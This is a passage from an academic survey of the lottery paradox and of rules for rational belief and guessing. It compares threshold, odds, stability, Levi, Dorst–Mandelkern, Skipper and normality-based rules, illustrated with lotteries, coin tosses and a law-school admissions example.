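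The list of ten options has one step, at 0.085. A threshold between 0.915 and 0.92 therefore produces consistent beliefs, the strongest of which is that the least likely option is wrong. A slightly lower threshold adds the belief that the option at 0.085 is wrong, and the conjunction principle fails. A person would have to fit the threshold very closely to the distribution, and it is hard to see what could justify that choice except the wish to avoid the paradox.

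### Weighted lotteries

Staffel (2015), in *Beliefs, buses and lotteries*, objects that rules of this kind permit believing that a ticket will lose once a lottery is uneven enough. Her example applies the stability rule, with θ = 0.5, to six tickets whose chances of winning are 0.5, 0.3, 0.11, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. "Ticket 1 or ticket 2 will win" is stable because ticket 2's chance of 0.3 is greater than the last four tickets' combined chance of 0.2. The holder of ticket 3 may therefore believe that it will lose, although its chance of winning is 0.11. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, the same rule forbids believing that a given ticket will lose, although the probability that it will lose is 0.999.

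The odds rule at θ = 0.8 also lets the holder of ticket 3 believe it will lose, since 0.11 is less than a quarter of 0.5.

Staffel shows that the problem extends beyond lotteries. Six people watched a football match from different sections of the stadium, and one of them got in by jumping the fence. The only evidence is the share of fence-jumpers in each section, with the same six figures as before. The stability rule then permits believing on these statistics alone that the person from the third section paid.

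A defender of the stability rule can reply that a person may adopt a weaker stable statement. In the six-ticket lottery, "the winner is ticket 1, 2 or 3" is also stable, and so is the certainty that one of the six will win. If the stakes or the person's attention to the chance of error required certainty in every lottery, no lottery belief would be acceptable. Staffel answers that these considerations would then rule out lottery beliefs by themselves, leaving little for stability to explain. Any set of probabilities can describe a lottery, so a rule based only on probabilities cannot forbid all lottery beliefs unless it forbids every uncertain belief.

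This argument assumes that lottery beliefs are irrational however lopsided the lottery is. This intuition about cases seems weaker when one ticket is almost certain to win. Even without this assumption, the comparison between 0.89 and 0.999 is a problem, because a rule that permits the less probable belief and forbids the more probable one needs some further justification.

### Distributions drawn at random

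The examples so far are hand-picked. Douven and Rott asked how often each rule would yield at least one uncertain belief if a person's probabilities were random. They sampled from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, which makes every way of dividing the probability among the possibilities equally likely.

With three possibilities, each distribution corresponds to a point in a triangle, and the answer is the share of the triangle's area where the rule yields an uncertain belief. Rott (2017), in *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States*, worked out the cases of three and four possibilities exactly. Larger cases are too complicated for this, so Douven and Rott estimated them by simulation, using a million random distributions for most figures and ten million for the stability rule with 1,000 possibilities. They simulated the odds rule with up to 25,000 possibilities.

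These are their results at θ = 0.9, a value that several philosophers have proposed for belief.

| Number of possibilities | Threshold rule | Odds rule | Stability rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.510 | 0.387 | 0.182 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.937 | 0.130 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.117 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.116 |

As the number of possibilities grows, the chance of an uncertain belief rises to practically 1 under the threshold and odds rules but falls under the stability rule. With θ = 0.99 and 1,000 possibilities, the chance under the stability rule is 0.010. Douven and Rott conclude that the stability rule is only slightly less sceptical than a rule that requires certainty.

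Under the stability rule, however, Douven and Rott prove that the chance has an approximate lower bound of (1 − θ)/θ, which is 0.111 at θ = 0.9. The easiest way to get a stable belief is to exclude only the least likely possibility, which works if its probability is less than (1 − θ)/θ times that of the second least likely. When there are very many possibilities, the smallest probability is about equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the second smallest, so at θ = 0.9 the ratio of the two is below the required one ninth about one time in nine. Counting beliefs that exclude two or more possibilities raises the chance only slightly. With 1,000 possibilities and θ = 0.9, about 96 per cent of the successful draws contained a stable statement that excluded just one possibility.

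These figures include any uncertain belief, however little it rules out. With 1,000 possibilities, the probability of the least likely one averages one in a million. A person who follows the stability rule will usually either have no uncertain belief or believe only that this one possibility is false.

The scores of the other two rules also need careful interpretation. In a typical draw of 1,000 possibilities, the most likely one has a probability of about 0.0075. Under the threshold rule at θ = 0.9, a person should then believe that each possibility is false, so the rule's perfect score includes inconsistent sets of beliefs. The odds rule discards more than half of the possibilities, and the rest have a combined probability of only about 0.8, below θ.

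### If the draws favoured nearly even distributions

A uniform draw produces very uneven distributions. With ten possibilities, the most likely has an average probability of 0.29 and the least likely 0.01. All ten probabilities fall between 0.08 and 0.12 in only about one draw in 24 million, so a sample of a million would probably contain no distribution like the ten-option list. The simulations therefore provide almost no evidence about nearly even distributions.

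Douven and Rott justify the uniform draw by saying that, in advance, a rational person's probabilities are no more likely to lie in one region than in another. That is reasonable for comparing rules in general, but it may not suit a particular subject. For example, if someone is guessing the last digit of a stranger's phone number, their probabilities are much more likely to be nearly equal than lopsided.

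Suppose the draws mildly favoured even distributions, by weighting each one in proportion to the product of its probabilities, which is largest when they are all equal. With many possibilities, the chance that the least likely one is small enough to exclude would then be about ((1 − θ)/θ)². At θ = 0.9, the stability rule would yield an uncertain belief in little more than 1 per cent of draws, compared with 11.6 per cent in the simulations.

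A stronger preference for evenness would also affect the odds rule. If every probability stayed within 20 per cent of an equal share, no possibility could be more than 1.5 times as likely as another. For any θ of 0.6 or more, neither the odds rule nor the stability rule would ever yield an uncertain belief, even with thousands of possibilities. Given enough possibilities, the threshold rule would still always yield an uncertain belief, and its beliefs would be inconsistent.

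### Many possibilities and irrelevant ones

Stable beliefs also become harder to hold as the number of open possibilities grows. Flaminio and colleagues show that if a person's threshold beliefs obey the conjunction principle and leave *n* possibilities open, the strongest of them must have a probability greater than *n*/(*n* + 1). That probability must be more than 0.9 for nine open possibilities and more than 0.999 for 999.

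Douven and Rott report a corresponding limit that the philosopher Gerhard Schurz proved. If the threshold is fixed in advance, a stable system of beliefs must leave open fewer than 1/(1 − θ) possibilities, where θ now stands for the probability that every belief must reach. At a threshold of 0.9, that is fewer than ten. Ordinary inquiries easily involve more possibilities than that. Douven and Rott mention a study that tried to predict dementia from six risk factors with three levels each, which together with the two outcomes give 2 × 3⁶ = 1,458 possibilities.

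The limit creates a problem even for beliefs about small matters, because a person can always take something irrelevant into account. Staffel gives an example with two statements, *p* and *q*, and the stability rule at θ = 0.5.

| Case | Probability | Probability of each half after adding a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| *p* and *q* | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| *p* but not *q* | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| *q* but not *p* | 0.18 | 0.09 |
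| Neither | 0.06 | 0.03 |

At first the person may believe *p*, which has a probability of 0.76, because the less likely of the two *p* cases (0.32) is more probable than the two other cases together (0.24). If the person also considers how an unrelated coin landed, each case splits into two equal halves. The smallest *p* case is now only 0.16, while the cases without *p* still total 0.24, so *p* is no longer stable. The strongest belief left is that *p* or *q* is true. Staffel notes that Schurz proved a general result. If *t* is the threshold for belief beforehand, considering an irrelevant matter with at least *t*/(1 − *t*) possible outcomes always destroys uncertain beliefs. At a threshold of 0.9, nine outcomes are enough.

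The odds rule works better with the coin toss, which halves the probability of every possibility and so leaves the ratios the same. Dividing the possibilities unequally does affect the rule. If a spinner splits only the likeliest possibility into several parts, that possibility loses its advantage. Lin and Kelly accept that what a person should believe depends on the question, and they offer proofs that no rule with the features they want can avoid this. Leitgeb also relies on the question at issue, which lets him treat the same lottery differently in different contexts.

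### Learning from an even or nearly even start

New evidence can make a distribution more uneven, so a person who starts with no uncertain beliefs may acquire some. The three rules handle this differently.

Lin and Kelly show that a person who combines beliefs from the threshold rule can lose a conclusion by learning something that follows from it. Suppose three options have probabilities of 0.19, 0.62 and 0.19, and θ is 0.8. Options 1 and 3 each have a 0.81 probability of being wrong, so the person believes that both are wrong and concludes that option 2 is right. If the person then learns that option 3 is wrong, the probability of option 1 rises to 0.235. The belief that option 1 is wrong no longer meets the threshold, so the person can no longer conclude that option 2 is right. The odds rule avoids this because eliminating an option does not change the ratios between the probabilities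 of those that remain.

*Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* studies how to revise all-or-nothing beliefs so that the result always agrees with updating the probabilities by conditionalization and then applying the stability rule in its original form. Earlier work had shown that, under plausible assumptions, the best-known policies for revising beliefs cannot match conditionalization. The 2025 paper proves exactly which policies the stability rule can produce. No simple ranking of possibilities by plausibility can represent these policies, so a person needs more than such a ranking to revise beliefs as the rule requires.

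Conditionalization preserves the ratios between probabilities, which has an unwelcome consequence when options are nearly equally likely. In the ten-option list, no option is more than 1.5 times as likely as another, and this stays true if the evidence only eliminates options. So at θ = 0.8, a person who follows either the odds rule or the stability rule never believes anything about the answer that is less than certain, even when only two options remain.

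Evidence that favours some options without eliminating the rest can have a greater effect. Flaminio and colleagues propose a form of revision in which a person who learns a statement uses Jeffrey's rule to raise its probability to the threshold and no further. If the initial distribution is even, the new beliefs obey the conjunction principle exactly when the statement leaves open fewer than *t*/(1 − *t*) possibilities, where *t* is the threshold. With ten equally likely options and a threshold of 0.8, the statement can leave open at most three.

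Suppose a fairly reliable source says that the answer is option 1, 2 or 3, and the person gives this report a probability of 0.8. Each of the three options then has a probability of about 0.267, and each of the other seven about 0.029. The report is now the person's strongest belief, because any statement that excludes one of the three options has a probability of at most 0.733. If the source had named four options, each would have a probability of 0.2. The person would then believe the report and also, with a probability of exactly 0.8, that each of the four is wrong. (Flaminio and colleagues count a statement as believed if it just reaches the threshold.)

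The odds rule at θ = 0.8 also permits belief in the report about three options, since each of the seven other options has a probability of 0.029, much less than a quarter of 0.267. The stability rule at the same θ does not, because those seven options have a combined probability of 0.2, which is more than a quarter of 0.267. It would permit the belief only if the report's probability were above 0.923.

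## Trading accuracy against informativeness

The threshold, odds and stability rules depend only on probabilities, so they give an answer no credit for how much it rules out, although people usually ask questions to narrow things down. Another approach, inspired by the philosopher William James, assumes that a speaker has two aims when answering, to say something true and to rule out as much as possible. In a fair lottery, ruling out more tickets makes an answer less likely to be true, so what a speaker should say depends on how they weigh the two aims.

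### Levi's rule

Isaac Levi, whose work also lies behind the odds rule, proposed a formula for this in 1967. Earlier theories allowed a person only to name one option or to suspend judgement completely. Levi added partial answers such as "red or white". Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, derives the formula from a weighted average of an answer's probability and its informational value. If all options count as equally informative, the score of an answer that covers *k* of *n* options is:

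score = P − *q* × *k*/*n*

P is the probability of the answer, and *q* is the person's boldness, from 0 to 1. At *q* = 0 only probability counts, so the person never goes beyond what is certain. A contradiction has zero probability and covers no options, so it scores 0, while the trivial answer that covers every option scores 1 − *q*. Boldness is capped at 1 because above that, a contradiction would score higher than the trivial answer.

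Olsson's example is a liquid that will turn red with probability 0.9, white with probability 0.09 or blue with probability 0.01. At *q* = 0.3, "red" scores 0.8 and "red or white" scores 0.79, so the person should predict red. At *q* = 0.2, "red or white" scores higher, with 0.857 against 0.833 for "red".

Adding an option to an answer raises P by that option's probability and costs *q*/*n*. The best answer therefore keeps every option with a probability above *q*/*n* and drops every option below it. With equal options, P is *k*/*n*, and the score becomes:

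score = (*k*/*n*) × (1 − *q*)

For any *q* below 1, this score rises with *k*, so the trivial answer is best. At *q* = 1, every answer scores zero, so the rule ranks them all equally. For anyone less bold than that, Levi's rule, like the odds and stability rules, implies that a fair lottery supports no uncertain answer to "Which ticket will win?"

Slight unevenness affects what may be asserted only for very bold people. If the tickets' chances range evenly from 0.0009 to 0.0011, the rule drops no ticket until *q* exceeds 0.9. At *q* = 1 it drops the less likely half, and the remaining 500 tickets have a combined probability of only 0.525.

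The verdict changes if the question is "Will ticket 7 win?" With only two options, the rule drops "yes" as soon as *q* exceeds 0.002. According to Olsson's *Levi and the Lottery* (2006), Levi allows a person to accept "ticket 7 will lose" as an answer to this question. Olsson adds that nobody may accept answers to several such questions at once, which blocks Kyburg's paradox. A person may still go through the tickets one at a time, treating each loss as settled before moving on. Olsson shows that with a million tickets and a threshold of 0.99, this process stops when 99 tickets remain. That avoids a contradiction, but the person now believes that the winner is among 99 tickets that initially had a combined chance of about 1 in 10,000.

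### A formula based on ordinary guesses

*Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern 2021) begins with an example of the guesses people find natural. Latif has offers from four law schools, and earlier applicants' choices suggest a 38% chance that he will go to Yale, 30% Harvard, 20% Stanford and 12% NYU. If asked where Latif will go, someone might sensibly guess "Yale" or "Yale or Harvard". "Not Yale" would be a strange answer, even though it is more probable (62%) than "Yale" (38%).

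Levi's rule never selects "Yale" here. Harvard's 0.30 is more than an equal share of 0.25, so no permitted value of *q* drops it. Dorst and Mandelkern propose a different formula:

value = P × *J*^(share of options ruled out)

The exponent is the answer's informativeness. A false answer is worth nothing, a true answer that rules out nothing is worth 1, and a true answer that rules out nearly everything is worth nearly *J*. *J*, which is at least 1, measures how much a person cares about being informative. "Yale" rules out three of the four schools, so its value is 0.38 × *J*^0.75.

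| Value of *J* | Best answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.67 | One of the four | 1 |
| 1.67 to 2.80 | Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.88 |
| 2.80 to 10.25 | Yale or Harvard | 0.68 |
| Above 10.25 | Yale | 0.38 |

Each boundary is the *J* at which two neighbouring answers have the same value. It equals the ratio of the larger probability to the smaller, raised to the power *n*. For "Yale or Harvard" and "Yale", this is (0.68/0.38)⁴, or 10.25.

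Dorst and Mandelkern prove that, for any number of options from one to all of them, some *J* makes an answer with that many options best. They call this optionality. In the proof, options are added from most to least likely, so each adds no more probability than the one before it, while the total keeps growing. The ratio between successive totals therefore falls, and the values of *J* at which the best number of options changes come in order.

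The formula determines which options belong in an answer of a given length, but the person chooses the length. Dorst and Mandelkern think *J* can vary between questions, and that phrases such as "surely" or "I'd guess" help show which value a speaker is using. They also propose that people should generally say their best guess, which makes the formula relevant to assertion.

### What the formula recommends for equal options

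With *n* equal options, an answer that names *k* of them has the value:

value = (*k*/*n*) × *J*^(1 − *k*/*n*)

The boundary between naming *k* + 1 options and naming *k* is at *J* = ((*k* + 1)/*k*)ⁿ. For four options, the boundaries are (4/3)⁴ ≈ 3.16, (3/2)⁴ ≈ 5.06 and 2⁴ = 16. The trivial answer, which names all four, is therefore best up to a *J* of about 3.16, and naming a single option is best only from 16.

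| Number of equal options | Trivial answer is best up to *J* = | Single option is best from *J* = |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3.16 | 16 |
| 10 | 2.87 | 1,024 |
| 1,000 | 2.72 | 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹ |

In a large fair lottery, practically nobody should name a single ticket, but anyone with a *J* above 2.72 should say something uncertain. The best number of tickets to name is about *n* divided by the natural logarithm of *J*. For 1,000 tickets and *J* = 12, this is 1,000/2.485, or 402.4, and the best whole number is 402. Naming 402 tickets has a value of 1.78, compared with 1 for the trivial answer and 0.012 for a single ticket.

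The best answer excludes some tickets but not all, because each ticket dropped lowers the probability of being right by a larger percentage than the one before. At *J* = 12, each ticket dropped multiplies the value of a true answer by about 1.0025, a gain of 0.25%. Dropping the first of 1,000 tickets lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so the gain exceeds the loss. When about 402 tickets remain, dropping one more lowers the remaining probability by about 0.25%, and the gain and loss cancel out. Under Levi's rule, by contrast, the gain and loss are the same for every ticket, so either no exclusion is worthwhile or all of them are.

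The formula hardly ever selects the typical lottery statement. "Ticket 7 will lose" is true if any of the other 999 tickets wins, and it is the best answer only if *J* is between about 2.720 and 2.722. Almost anyone who prefers it to saying nothing should exclude more tickets. Once *J* exceeds about 7.39, the best answer is more likely to be false than true.

### Filtering and ties

The formula gives the number of tickets but not which ones. Dorst and Mandelkern restrict the choice with a constraint called filtering, taken from Holguín's *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing* (2022). It requires an answer that includes an option to include every likelier option too. "Yale or Stanford" violates filtering because it leaves out Harvard, which is likelier than Stanford. Replacing Stanford with Harvard raises the probability from 0.58 to 0.68 without changing the informativeness, so "Yale or Stanford"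 cannot be the best answer at any *J*.

The constraint has two versions, which differ only when options are tied. In the strict version, an answer that includes an option must also include every likelier option. In the weak version, it must include every equally likely option as well. The list of ten options with probabilities from 0.08 to 0.12 has two options at 0.10, in fifth and sixth place. A five-option answer would have to include the top four and only one of these two, which the strict version allows but the weak version forbids.

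In a fair lottery, the strict version rules out no answer, so it permits any of the more than 10²⁹⁰ possible sets of 402 tickets. The weak version permits only the trivial answer, since anyone who names one ticket must name them all.

Dorst and Mandelkern prefer the strict version because it seems fine to guess that a fair coin will land heads. They add that the weak version would follow if a guess had to be better than every alternative, not just as good as any.

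Holguín's first attempt at a rule for what a person may think treats ties in the second way. A person's best guess is the most likely option or, if several options tie, the statement that one of them is right. In the fair lottery, the best guess is the trivial answer. But if one ticket is very slightly more likely to win than the rest, the rule lets a person think that it will win. Holguín accepts that a person may think something with an arbitrarily low probability, however small its lead, though suspending judgement is also reasonable. He does not extend this to assertion, which he thinks needs stronger evidence.

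### Is naming 402 tickets acceptable?

A defender of the formula can argue that if someone may call heads on a coin toss, it is hard to see why naming two faces of a die, or 402 tickets, should be irrational. The speaker breaks no rule of probability and may know that another choice would have been just as good.

However, calling heads may be a special kind of guess. Teague, in *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry*, describes it as just taking one's pick, which doesn't reflect one's reasons. It would be odd to ask someone for their *best* guess about a fair coin, because that suggests they might have evidence about the result. A list of 402 tickets is also just a pick, so a hearer learns something about the speaker's choice from it but nothing about the draw.

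Such a list may even mislead, because someone who hears 402 tickets listed could infer that they have better chances than the other 598. Similarly, on a theory presented in a post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, guessing "red or blue" when blue is no more likely than yellow is odd because it conveys that blue is more likely.

Dorst and Mandelkern recognise that people avoid naming one option while leaving out another with a similar probability. If Yale and Harvard each had a 40% chance and the other two schools 10% each, "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" would sound bizarre. They suggest that people tend to choose a *J* at which their answer is clearly better than its rivals. In a fair lottery, no uncertain answer can be clearly better, because swapping one ticket for another always gives an equally good answer, so this tendency favours the trivial answer. But Dorst and Mandelkern treat it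 only as a tendency, so naming 402 tickets remains permissible.

It would also be hard to dismiss *J* = 12 as unreasonably bold, because "Yale" is the best answer in the law-school example only when *J* is above 10.25. The theory allows a person to use a lower *J* for lotteries, but nothing in the formula justifies doing so.

Small differences between the tickets' chances give the person a reason to name some tickets and not others, but they don't make the answer much safer. If the chances range evenly from 0.0009 to 0.0011, the best answer at *J* = 12 names the 388 likeliest tickets, which have a combined probability of 0.412. For the ten-option list, it names the four likeliest options, which have a combined probability of 0.45 instead of the 0.40 they would have if all ten were equal. Both answers are still more likely to be wrong than right.

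The result is therefore acceptable in a guessing game, where everyone understands that the player has to pick, but it is much harder to defend as a reply to someone who wants to know which ticket will win.

### Skipper's alternative

The philosopher Mattias Skipper proposed a different measure of informativeness in 2023, which Linnemann and Azhar (2024) discuss in *Better permissible guesses*. Skipper keeps the rest of Dorst and Mandelkern's approach but replaces the share of options ruled out with a logarithm:

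value = P × *J*^ln(*n*/*k*)

For equal options, this simplifies to (*n*/*k*) raised to the power ln *J* − 1. The trivial answer is best when *J* is below about 2.72, naming a single option is best when *J* is above it, and every answer has the same value at the boundary. The boundary is the same for a coin, a die and a lottery, whereas Dorst and Mandelkern's formula requires a *J* of 4 for calling heads, 64 for naming one face of a die and about 10³⁰¹ for naming one of 1,000 tickets.

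This removes the odd recommendation to name 402 tickets, but the new recommendation is arguably worse. At *J* = 12, the recommendation is to name one ticket, and that answer will be wrong 999 times in 1,000.

Skipper's formula also makes the comparison between two answers independent of how finely the other options are divided. Dorst and Mandelkern consider a version of the law-school example in which 32 schools, each with a 1% chance, replace Stanford and NYU. Under their formula, "Yale" beats "Yale or Harvard" only if *J* is above about 390 million, compared with 10.25 in the original version. Under Skipper's, the boundary is about 2.32 in both versions. Dorst and Mandelkern think people would be more inclined to say "Yale or Harvard" in the second version, because these two schools stand out from the rest. That may be right, but it hardly seems to justify so large a change in the boundary.

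Skipper's measure violates optionality. Linnemann and Azhar discuss his example of three horses, Ajax, Benji and Cody, with chances of 0.50, 0.26 and 0.24. Under Skipper's formula, "Ajax or Benji" is never the best answer, because the best answer jumps from all three horses to Ajax alone as *J* rises past about 1.88. Under Dorst and Mandelkern's formula, "Ajax or Benji" is the best answer when *J* is between 2.28 and 3.51.

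When the options are nearly equally likely, partial answers are best under Skipper's formula only for a narrow range of *J*. With the ten-option list, the trivial answer is best up to a *J* of about 2.21, and the most likely option alone is best from about 2.64, although its probability is only 0.12. Under Dorst and Mandelkern's formula, that single option is best only from about 830. The two formulas share the same general idea, so this difference shows how much the results depend on how informativeness is measured.

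### Doing without a formula

Linnemann and Azhar avoid choosing a measure by calling an answer permissible if no other answer does better on either probability or informativeness without doing worse on the other. Economists call such an option Pareto optimal. Among answers with the same number of options, the permissible ones are the most probable. In the law-school example, these are the same four answers that Dorst and Mandelkern's formula allows. Without a number like *J*, the theory does not determine which of the four a person should give.

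When all options are equally probable, every answer is permissible, so a five-horse race has 31 permissible answers. Linnemann and Azhar also give a nearly even race, in which the chances are 0.21, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.19. Only seven answers are permissible there: either of the two favourites, both favourites together, the top three, the top three with either of the last two, and all five. These slight differences in probability exclude most of the possible answers, but they raise the probability of the best two-horse answer only from 0.40 to 0.42.

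In any distribution, the *k* most likely of *n* options have a combined probability of at least *k*/*n*. Only in the even distribution is it exactly *k*/*n* for every *k*, so that distribution offers the worst trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. The evidence helps more the further the combined probability rises above *k*/*n*. If one horse has a 0.9 chance of winning, for example, a person can name that horse and very probably be right.

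Linnemann and Azhar concede that their theory permits strange answers when the distribution is exactly even. Someone with no idea how many piano tuners work in Chicago might treat every number from 10 to 10,000 as equally likely, and could then guess "11 or 37 or 235". Linnemann and Azhar attribute this to the unrealistic assumption that the distribution is exactly even. This reply works fairly well for estimates of a quantity, because a person's probabilities will usually be higher around some plausible value, so the most likely numbers form a range. It helps less with lottery tickets, since worn balls could make any scattered set of numbers slightly more likely to be drawn.

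A better remedy is to find reasons that make the distribution less even. Linnemann and Azhar show how to do this for the piano tuners by dividing the question into easier ones:

1. Chicago has about 3 million people. At four people per household, that makes 750,000 households.
2. If one household in 50 has a piano, there are 15,000 pianos.
3. If owners have each piano tuned three times a year, they need 45,000 tunings.
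4. A tuner who does three tunings a day on 150 days a year completes 450, so the city needs about 100 tuners.

Each step is uncertain, but a person can usually say more about household size than about the number of tuners. The final estimate concentrates probability around 100, so a fairly narrow answer becomes much more likely to be true. This is impossible in a fair lottery, where by assumption no further reasoning will distinguish the tickets.

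### Guesses that conflict across questions

All these theories judge an answer relative to a question, which creates a puzzle that Teague describes. A person asked where Latif will go may guess "Yale", but the same person should guess "no" when asked whether Latif will go to Yale, since the chance is only 38%. The two guesses contradict each other even though the evidence has not changed.

Dorst and Mandelkern, like Holguín, reply that guesses are relative to questions, so a person can rationally hold both guesses. Teague objects that the two questions are often part of a single inquiry. One sensible way to work out where Latif will go is to consider each school in turn, which makes sense only if the answer about Yale limits what the person may say about the larger question. It also sounds wrong to guess that Latif won't go to Yale while wondering which of the four schools, including Yale,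 he will choose.

The conflict is even sharper in a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets. Under Dorst and Mandelkern's formula, anyone with a *J* above about 1.002 should answer "no" when asked whether any given ticket will win. At *J* = 12, that person may also answer "one of tickets 1 to 402" when asked which ticket will win. Each of the "no" answers about those 402 tickets rules out a possibility that the longer answer includes, and all 1,000 "no" answers together recreate Kyburg's paradox. Olsson's ban on combining answers to different questions would block the paradox, but it would also prevent the person from combining answers to the smaller questions to answer the larger one. Teague leaves the puzzle unsolved and still finds the individual guesses about Latif intuitively correct.

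## Grouping equal possibilities into unequal answers

Because a person's guesses depend on the question, they can conflict. But this dependence can also help a speaker, because equally probable possibilities sometimes fall into groups with very different probabilities.

Suppose someone is about to toss 100 fair coins. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sequences of heads and tails, all equally probable, so asking which sequence will come up is like asking which ticket will win a fair lottery. If we ask instead how many heads there will be, the same sequences fall into 101 groups, one for each answer from 0 to 100. Only one sequence has 100 heads, while about 10²⁹ have exactly 50. The probability of getting between 30 and 70 heads is about 0.99997.

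"Between 30 and 70" excludes 60 of the 101 answers, so its informativeness is 0.59. Its probability and informativeness add up to 1.59, compared with 1 in a fair lottery, because the excluded answers contain only a tiny share of the sequences. That share is still more than 10²⁵ sequences, each exactly as probable as any sequence that the statement allows. A speaker who says "between 30 and 70" therefore rules out many sequences without special evidence against any of them.

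There are few natural ways to group lottery tickets into unequal answers. Sorting 1,000 tickets into odd and even numbers, or into blocks of 100, gives equally probable answers. Sorting them by number of digits does not, since 900 of the numbers have three digits, but hardly anyone would want to know how many digits the winning number has. The one natural uneven grouping is "this ticket or another", which is what a ticket holder cares about.

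### One lottery under two questions

Leitgeb uses this grouping to explain why people are ambivalent about lottery statements. On his view, a belief must be stable under new evidence, and the question being asked determines which evidence counts.

If the question is which ticket will win, the evidence could narrow the field to tickets 7 and 8, so the person may believe only that some ticket will win. If the question is whether ticket 7 will win, there are only two answers, and neither singles out ticket 8. "Ticket 7 will lose" is then stable, so the person may believe it.

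The table applies the stability rule at θ = 0.99 to these two questions and to two intermediate ones.

| Question | Probabilities of the answers | Strongest belief |
|---|---|---|
| Which ticket will win? | 1,000 answers at 0.001 | Some ticket will win |
| Will ticket 7 win? | 0.001 and 0.999 | Ticket 7 will lose |
| Which of tickets 1 to 9 will win, if any? | Nine at 0.001, one at 0.991 | None of the nine will win |
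| Which of tickets 1 to 10 will win, if any? | Ten at 0.001, one at 0.99 | Some ticket will win |

A person can combine beliefs freely within each question. Kyburg's paradox does not arise, because it requires combining 1,000 beliefs that each belong to a different question. However, the last two rows show how easily these beliefs are lost. Someone who has ruled out nine tickets must stop ruling out any of them when they consider a tenth, even though they have learned nothing about the draw.

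### A coin that nobody will toss

Dorr, Goodman and Hawthorne (2014), in *Knowing Against the Odds*, describe a row of 1,000 fair coins that someone will toss in order, stopping at the first heads. If all the coins were tossed, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally probable sequences. Grouping them by the position of the first heads gives answers with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The tosser will reach coin 1,000 only if the first 999 all land tails, which has a probability of less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

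It seems a person can know in advance that this will not happen. But that leads to a puzzle, because the following four claims cannot all be true.

1. The person knows that the tosser will not reach coin 1,000.
2. If the person knows that the tosser will not reach a certain coin, the person knows that the coin before it will not land tails, since tails would take the tosser on to the next coin.
3. If the person knows that a certain coin will not land tails, the person knows that the tosser will not reach it.
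4. The person does not know that the tosser will not reach coin 1.

Applying the second and third claims to each coin in turn, from coin 1,000 backwards, eventually contradicts the fourth. Dorr and colleagues reject the third. There must be a first coin that the person knows the tosser will not reach. The person also knows that the coin just before it won't land tails, even though it is fair and the tosser might reach it.

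This sounds strange, but rejecting the first claim would have wide consequences. For example, a maple tree sheds all its leaves every winter. In any given hour, a particular leaf will probably stay on the tree, but people ordinarily think they know that it will be gone by February. If nobody could know that a long run of tails will end, it is hard to see how anyone could know that the leaf will fall.

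Dorr and colleagues keep the weaker principle that if the tosser will in fact toss a coin, then for all the person knows, it will land tails. To make this consistent with the rest of their account, they deny that people who know something always know that they know it. *Coin trials* (Smith 2018) takes up their parallel argument about justified belief.

If speakers may assert only what they know, a non-trivial flat assertion about a chance process would be proper here. The speaker could say outright that the tosser will not reach coin 1,000.

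### Believing that things are not too abnormal

In *Knowledge from Probability*, Goodman and Salow (2021) offer a rule for where such beliefs should stop. They measure how normal a situation is by the probability of the answer that is true in it. Situation A is sufficiently more normal than situation B if, given that the actual situation is no more normal than A, the probability that it is more normal than B is at least *t*. A person may rule out a situation if the evidence allows another that is sufficiently more normal.

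The person lists the answers to the question from most to least probable, always adding tied answers at the same time, and stops when their total probability reaches *t*. The person's strongest belief is then that one of the listed answers is right. This treatment of ties amounts to the weak version of filtering, so in a fair lottery, where all tickets are tied, the only supported answer to "Which ticket will win?" is the trivial one, that one of the tickets will.

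In the coin-tossing case with *t* = 0.99, the most normal outcome is heads on the first toss. The first six answers have a total probability of 0.984, which is below the threshold, and the first seven have 0.992. The person may therefore believe that heads will come within seven tosses. If so, the tosser may reach coin 7, but it will not land tails and the tosser will not reach coin 8. The claim about coin 7 is less surprising than it sounds, because the chance that the tosser reaches it and it lands tails is only 1 in 128.

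But such beliefs are poor premises for a bet. Suppose the person treats it as settled that heads will come within seven tosses. Then if the tosser reaches coin 6, it has a 2/3 chance of landing heads, and if the tosser reaches coin 7, it is certain to. *Giving your knowledge half a chance* (Bacon 2014) shows more generally that coin tosses are not independent given what a person knows in such cases. Bacon notes that this is uncomfortable for philosophers such as Williamson, who give probabilities based on knowledge a central role.

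### The four rules applied to 100 coins

The results for the number of heads in 100 tosses differ widely, even with the same threshold of 0.9.

| Rule | Strongest belief about the number of heads | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | None, since each of the 101 answers counts as wrong | Not applicable |
| Odds rule | Between 40 and 60 | 0.965 |
| Stability rule | Between 5 and 95 | Practically 1 |
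| Goodman and Salow's rule | Between 42 and 58 | 0.911 |

The threshold rule still leads to contradiction, because even the most probable answer, 50 heads, has a probability of only 0.08. Smith, in *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness*, adds that the rule would permit an arbitrary collection of beliefs, such as that there will be at least 44 heads, at most 56, and not exactly 50. The stability rule is again by far the most cautious. Grouping the sequences therefore helps with all the rules that respect the conjunction principle, but to different degrees.

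Goodman and Salow (2022), in *Epistemology Normalized*, argue that people need beliefs of this kind to learn from measurements. In their example, Bjorn steps on a cheap scale that reads 175.4 pounds. The scale's error comes partly from many small, independent chance events, much as the number of heads comes from many independent tosses. If Bjorn may not believe that the number of heads will be fairly close to 50, it is hard to see how he could learn roughly what he weighs. They also think someone who sees a coin land heads 100 times in a row can learn that it has two heads, which requires ruling out a lucky run with a fair coin.

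### Nearly equal answers and separate questions

A small inequality can have a large effect under Goodman and Salow's rule. Suppose Alice holds 999 lottery tickets and each of a million other people holds 1,000. If the question is who will win and *t* is 0.99, the list includes everyone except Alice. A person may then believe that Alice will lose but may not believe this of anyone else, although her chance of losing is only about one in a billion higher than each of theirs.

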